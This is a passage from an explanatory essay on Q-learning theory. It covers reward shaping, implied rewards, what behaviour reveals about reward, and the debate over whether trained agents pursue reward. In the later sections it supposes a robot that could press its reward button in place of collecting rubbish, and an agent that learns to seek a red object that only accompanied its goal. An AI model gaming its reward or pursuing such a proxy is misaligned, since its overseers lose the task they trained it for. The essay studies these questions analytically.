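γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The same policies are then optimal with and without the extra reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Ng and colleagues showed that any other change can make the agent learn a worse policy unless we know more about the environment.

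The theorem gives a new interpretation of shared error. Suppose the values are Q*(s,a) + b(s), and let the potential be −b(s). The extra reward for a step is then b(s) − γb(s′), and its discounted sum along any path from s₀ is

[b(s₀) − γb(s₁)] + γ[b(s₁) − γb(s₂)] + γ²[b(s₂) − γb(s₃)] + …

Adding b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward r at every step changes the return from s₀ by b(s₀) whatever the agent does, because all the other added terms cancel in the discounted sum if b is bounded. So Q*(s,a) + b(s) is the exact optimal value function for the new reward. Klassen points out that the values of any policy also change by b(s), so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

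If all of Network A's values are 100 too high, γ is 0.99 and the task never ends, its values are exactly right for a version of the task that gives 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 more unit of reward at every step. If the task can end, the final step must give an extra 100 instead, because there is no later value to subtract.

We could also subtract the state's optimal value from each action's value by setting b(s) = −V*(s), which turns 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0 into the advantages 0, −0.2 and −3.0. These are the exact optimal values for a reward that is zero for the best action and, for any other action, negative by the amount it falls short of the best. Under this reward, an agent that played perfectly would have a return of zero from every state.

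An error can change the agent's choice when bootstrapping carries it back from one state to another. In an earlier example, an agent could stop for a reward of 9.5 or continue to state B, where every value was 2 too high. This error acts like a bonus of 2 for acting in B. Shaping would also subtract 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the reward for entering B, which would cancel the discounted bonus. The learned values include the bonus but not the deduction, so the agent continues when it should stop.

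### Identical behaviour from different rewards

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a table-based Q-learner can get the effect of shaping from its starting values. One learner receives shaping rewards in addition to the ordinary rewards, while the other receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with Q-values that are higher by the state's potential, Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make identical changes to their tables.

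Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for moving from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 10, and γ is 0.9. The first learner's values start at zero, so its error is 1 + (0.9 × 10 − 2) = 8. The second learner's values start at the potentials, so its error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 8. With a step size of 0.1, both learners add 0.8 to the action's value.

In any state, the two tables differ by the same amount for every action, so the learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under greedy, epsilon-greedy or softmax selection. An observer who saw only their behaviour couldn't tell which one received the extra rewards. But if both learn successfully, one ends up with Q* and the other with Q* minus the potential.

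The starting values affect how quickly the agent learns, so the choice of potential matters in practice even though it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to find, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the values start too low.

### A reward for any set of values

We can also work backwards from any bounded Q-function to a reward for which it is correct:

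R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation, with R_Q as the reward. That equation has only one bounded solution, so Q is the exact optimal value function for R_Q, and an agent that acts greedily on Q is optimal for that reward. This holds even if Q comes from an untrained network. The difference between R_Q and the true expected reward is the Bellman error, calculated with the best next action.

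In the limit of advantage learning, the highest value in each state is V*(s) and every shortfall is 1/(1 − α) times the true one. To find the reward that matches these values, we subtract γE[V*(s′)], which equals Q*(s,a) minus the expected reward. Writing r for that expected reward, this leaves

R_Q(s,a) = r − α/(1 − α) · [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

With α = 0.9, the new reward includes a penalty of nine times the shortfall. For the actions worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0, the penalties are 0, 1.8 and 27. Subtracting them gives 10, 8 and −20, the values that advantage learning converges to.

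Unlike shaping rewards, these charges are tailored to one environment. Suppose the environment changed so that the third action was worth 12. If the designer kept the old charges, the action's value would be 12 − 27 = −15, and the agent would avoid the action that was now best. Potential-based shaping rewards would still not affect which policies are optimal in the new environment.

The method also works for an agent that plays badly. The agent that waited forever instead of collecting a reward of 10 had values of 9.94 for collecting and 9.96 for waiting. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding rewards are 9.94 for collecting and 9.96 − 0.99 × 9.96 = 0.0996 for each step of waiting. The agent maximises this reward perfectly, even though it earns nothing in the real task.

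It is therefore trivial to say that a greedy agent maximises some reward. Every policy is also optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. The substantive question is whether the agent maximises its training reward, or at least one that differs from it only in ways that don't matter.

### What behaviour reveals about the reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards an observer can't tell apart, even with unlimited data. They assume finitely many states and a known environment. Some of their results are:

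| What the observer knows | Rewards the observer can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-values | Rewards with the same expected reward for every state and action |
| The choice probabilities of a softmax agent, and its temperature | As above, plus rewards that differ by potential-based shaping |
| The optimal actions in every state | All rewards with the same optimal actions |

The softmax agent here chooses actions based on their optimal values. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, the scale of the reward is also uncertain, since doubling all the rewards and the temperature leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

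The true reward and the one implied by advantage learning have the same optimal actions, so an observer can't tell them apart from greedy behaviour. The observer could tell them apart from softmax behaviour, which depends on the size of the differences between the values. Network A's reward adds one unit per step to the true reward, which changes behaviour under neither rule, so an observer would have to look at the values themselves to detect it.

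Observers also usually see only the states the agent visits. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's paths place almost no constraint on the reward in unvisited states. That reward mainly has to be low enough that the agent would not gain by leaving its usual path.

Even the Q-values don't identify a reward function that would apply in an environment with different transitions. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. The reward might be 1 in either room, or 101 in the first and −99 in the second. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so the Q-values are the same. If the doors then change so that the action always leads to the first room, the reward is 1 in the first case and 101 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from the old Q-values can imply any expected reward wherever the transitions have changed, provided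 rewards can depend on the next state.

### Ranks and quantities

Economists distinguish ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, from cardinal utility, which also measures how far apart they are. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 describe this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. But suppose the person must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss has an average utility of 5 in both sets, so the first set favours B and the second favours the coin toss.

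Choices between gambles can therefore reveal cardinal utility. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, these choices determine utility up to a change of zero point and a positive change of scale. This is why, as Skalse and colleagues find, a perfect ranking of individual paths through an environment may not be enough to compute an optimal policy when outcomes are random.

Noisy rankings can contain more information than perfect ones. Suppose a judge compares two paths and makes mistakes according to the softmax formula, with a temperature of 1. The judge prefers the better path about 55 per cent of the time if the returns differ by 0.2, and about 95 per cent if they differ by 3. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how large the difference is, while perfect rankings would show only which path is better.

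A greedy agent uses only the order of its Q-values, but each value summarises a gamble over what may happen next. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B and a gamble that yields either A or C. To choose correctly for any probabilities, it needs the right spacing between the values of A, B and C, or some other way of making the same choices. Ordering actions correctly can therefore depend on quantitative information about later states, even when the Q-values of those actions are the wrong size.

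This doesn't imply that DQN has that information. The measurements of policy churn showed that its greedy action often changes when the learned gap is narrow. Many tasks also never require fine comparisons between gambles.

### A similar dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains compute values. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains don't by default measure the worth of different goods on one cardinal scale. People can have stable preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of values can reproduce. Hayden and Niv borrow Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry, and suggest that brains may learn policies directly. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose direct policy learning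 as a minimal model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), a policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of parameters. In support of value computation, *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally link values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices.

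Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy learning doesn't eliminate value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, but the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the action's value. REINFORCE, a simple example, uses the return that followed the action. Using only the immediate reward would generally produce a worse policy, except in tasks where choices don't affect later rewards. Such tasks are common in laboratories, which may have made value seem unnecessary. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that these methods need value to learn, though not to act.

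The reply is convincing about what the learning rule needs, but adding up rewards after the fact is a very limited way of representing value, because it doesn't require a stored prediction for each option. The dispute also only partly parallels the one about Q-learning, because Hayden and Niv are concerned with the worth of a single item, which corresponds to the reward r, not the expected return.

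### The case that the agent does estimate and maximise reward

A Q-network uses reward to learn how to rank actions. Each training target contains the reward for a step, which is the only part of the target that indicates which outcomes are good. If the designer reversed the sign of every reward, the same algorithm would learn to prefer different actions. Bootstrapping adds rewards to later values, so the network must estimate values in the same units as reward, not just rank the actions.

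On this view, Network A's 110 is still an estimate, though a bad one. A kitchen scale that nobody has set to zero gives the wrong weight for every apple, but it still measures weight because its reading depends on the apple's weight, and it can show which apple is heavier. Similarly, a Q-value can count as an estimate of return because training adjusts it in response to rewards and would, under good conditions, bring it closer to the expected return. A random number that happened to equal 10 would be accurate, but it would not be an estimate.

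Advantage learning complicates this argument. Its learning rule no longer trains the third action's value to match the return, so the learned value of −20 isn't a poor estimate of the true value of 7. But the best action's value of 10 is still an estimate of its return. The third action's learned value also still contains the information needed to recover its true value, because someone who knows that α is 0.9 can divide the learned shortfall of 30 by ten and subtract the result from 10 to get 7.

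The lazy operator discards even that information, yet the agent can still play optimally. So an agent doesn't need to estimate the return of every action to maximise return. The theorem still requires the highest value in each state to converge to V*, so the agent does estimate the return of its best action.

A trained agent may also fall short of maximising reward. Double DQN's score in Seaquest, for example, was well below the human score. DQN's training counted every positive reward as 1, so if we ignore discounting, an agent that perfectly maximised that reward would choose two one-point events over one 500-point event. If we judge the agent by the game's score, we may therefore mistake success at its training objective for failure.

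### The case that reward is not the goal

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of trained agents. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition is based on behaviour, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward internally.

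Turner argues that reward changes a network during training by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. For example, if a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training has not strengthened any computation that leads to pressing it. The robot may therefore keep collecting rubbish even if it could reach the button and get the reward directly.

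Turner argues that selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal. He also points out that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms that pursue this above all else.

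His main target was policy-gradient methods, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to Q-learning. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. The post calls for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms do so.

Q-learning supports Gwern's side better in one respect, because its values predict future reward whatever produces it. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 every ten steps by collecting rubbish, or 1 at every step by pressing the button. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever has a value of 100 and collecting rubbish has a value of about 9.6. A table-based Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every state will eventually rank the button first. It would then meet Turner's definition, at least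 for this choice.

Turner responds to convergence theorems of this kind by arguing that real agents don't try everything. The objection is reasonable for a robot that has never touched the button. A deep Q-network would still assign a value to pressing it, but that value would depend on how the network generalises from other states and actions. It could be higher or lower than the value of collecting rubbish, and neither the learning rule nor Turner's argument determines which.

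A simpler reason to doubt that a trained Q-network has reward as its goal is that its only input when it acts is the state. It doesn't receive the reward or a description of it. Many Atari games show the score on the screen, but the network can respond to it only as it responds to any other part of the image. Past rewards affect the choice only through the weights they helped to produce.

This is also true of advantage learning. Its wider gaps result from a penalty applied during training, and the finished agent doesn't compute the penalty when it acts. The implied reward with nine times the shortfall is our description of the values, and the agent doesn't contain it as a separate quantity.

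### Changing the reward after training

If the designer changes the reward after training so that the action with the highest estimated value no longer earns any, a greedy Q-network will keep taking that action for as long as its weights stay fixed. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the same debate, explains that when training has a cut-off, the agent only chooses actions from then on, whereas people continue to learn while they act.

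The result shows that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the current reward. It is weaker evidence that reward was never the goal, because the agent couldn't detect the change. Someone who works only for money will still come to work on the day the employer secretly stops paying. A fairer test has to give the agent some information about the new reward.

How an agent can respond depends on its design. Take the earlier choice between earning 1 on the way to a state worth 5 and earning nothing on the way to a state worth 7. With γ = 0.9, the second action is better, by 6.3 to 5.5. The designer then raises the first action's reward to 2, which makes it worth 6.5, and updates any reward model the agent uses:

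| Agent | Response without further training |
|---|---|
| Q-network | Keeps the old values and takes the second action |
| State values with a one-step model | Computes 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and switches to the first action |
| Planner with a full model and no stored values | Computes 6.5 and switches |

The agent in the second row resembles the deep V-learning agents that Kolomeytsev analysed, which use a predictive model to compare actions. It responds to the changed reward here because that reward is only one step away. If the designer changed a reward ten steps away, the agent's stored state values would be out of date and it could choose wrongly, while the planner would take the new reward into account. The claim that reward is an agent's goal is therefore more plausible for a planner, because a planner, unlike DQN, has an identifiable component that represents reward, and changing that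 component changes the planner's behaviour.

A Q-network can also adapt if the agent keeps learning, but how quickly depends on the learning rule. Suppose the three actions from earlier, worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0, each end the episode, and the third action's reward rises to 12. One exact Bellman update changes its value from 7 to 12, and the agent switches to it. Under advantage learning with α = 0.9, its value starts at −20. The first update raises it only to 12 − 0.9 × 30 = −15, and it doesn't overtake the best of the others until the ninth. In both cases the agent must try the third action for some reason other than its value, because a greedy agent would never choose it.

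The two rules respond equally quickly to the opposite change. If the first action's reward falls to zero, one exact update lowers its value to zero under either rule, and the agent switches to the second action. So the penalties of advantage learning delay the agent's response when a lower-valued action improves, but not when its preferred action gets worse.

None of these changes tests whether the agent learned to seek reward or something that accompanied it. An experimenter could test this in the maze with the red goal by moving the red object away from the goal and seeing where the agent goes. A network that values reaching the goal and one that values reaching the red object can have identical Q-values in every training state, and therefore identical training errors. Their values differ only in states where the goal and the red object are in different places, so the experimenter could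 not use the accuracy of the values or the ordering of the actions during training to determine which of the two the agent had learned.
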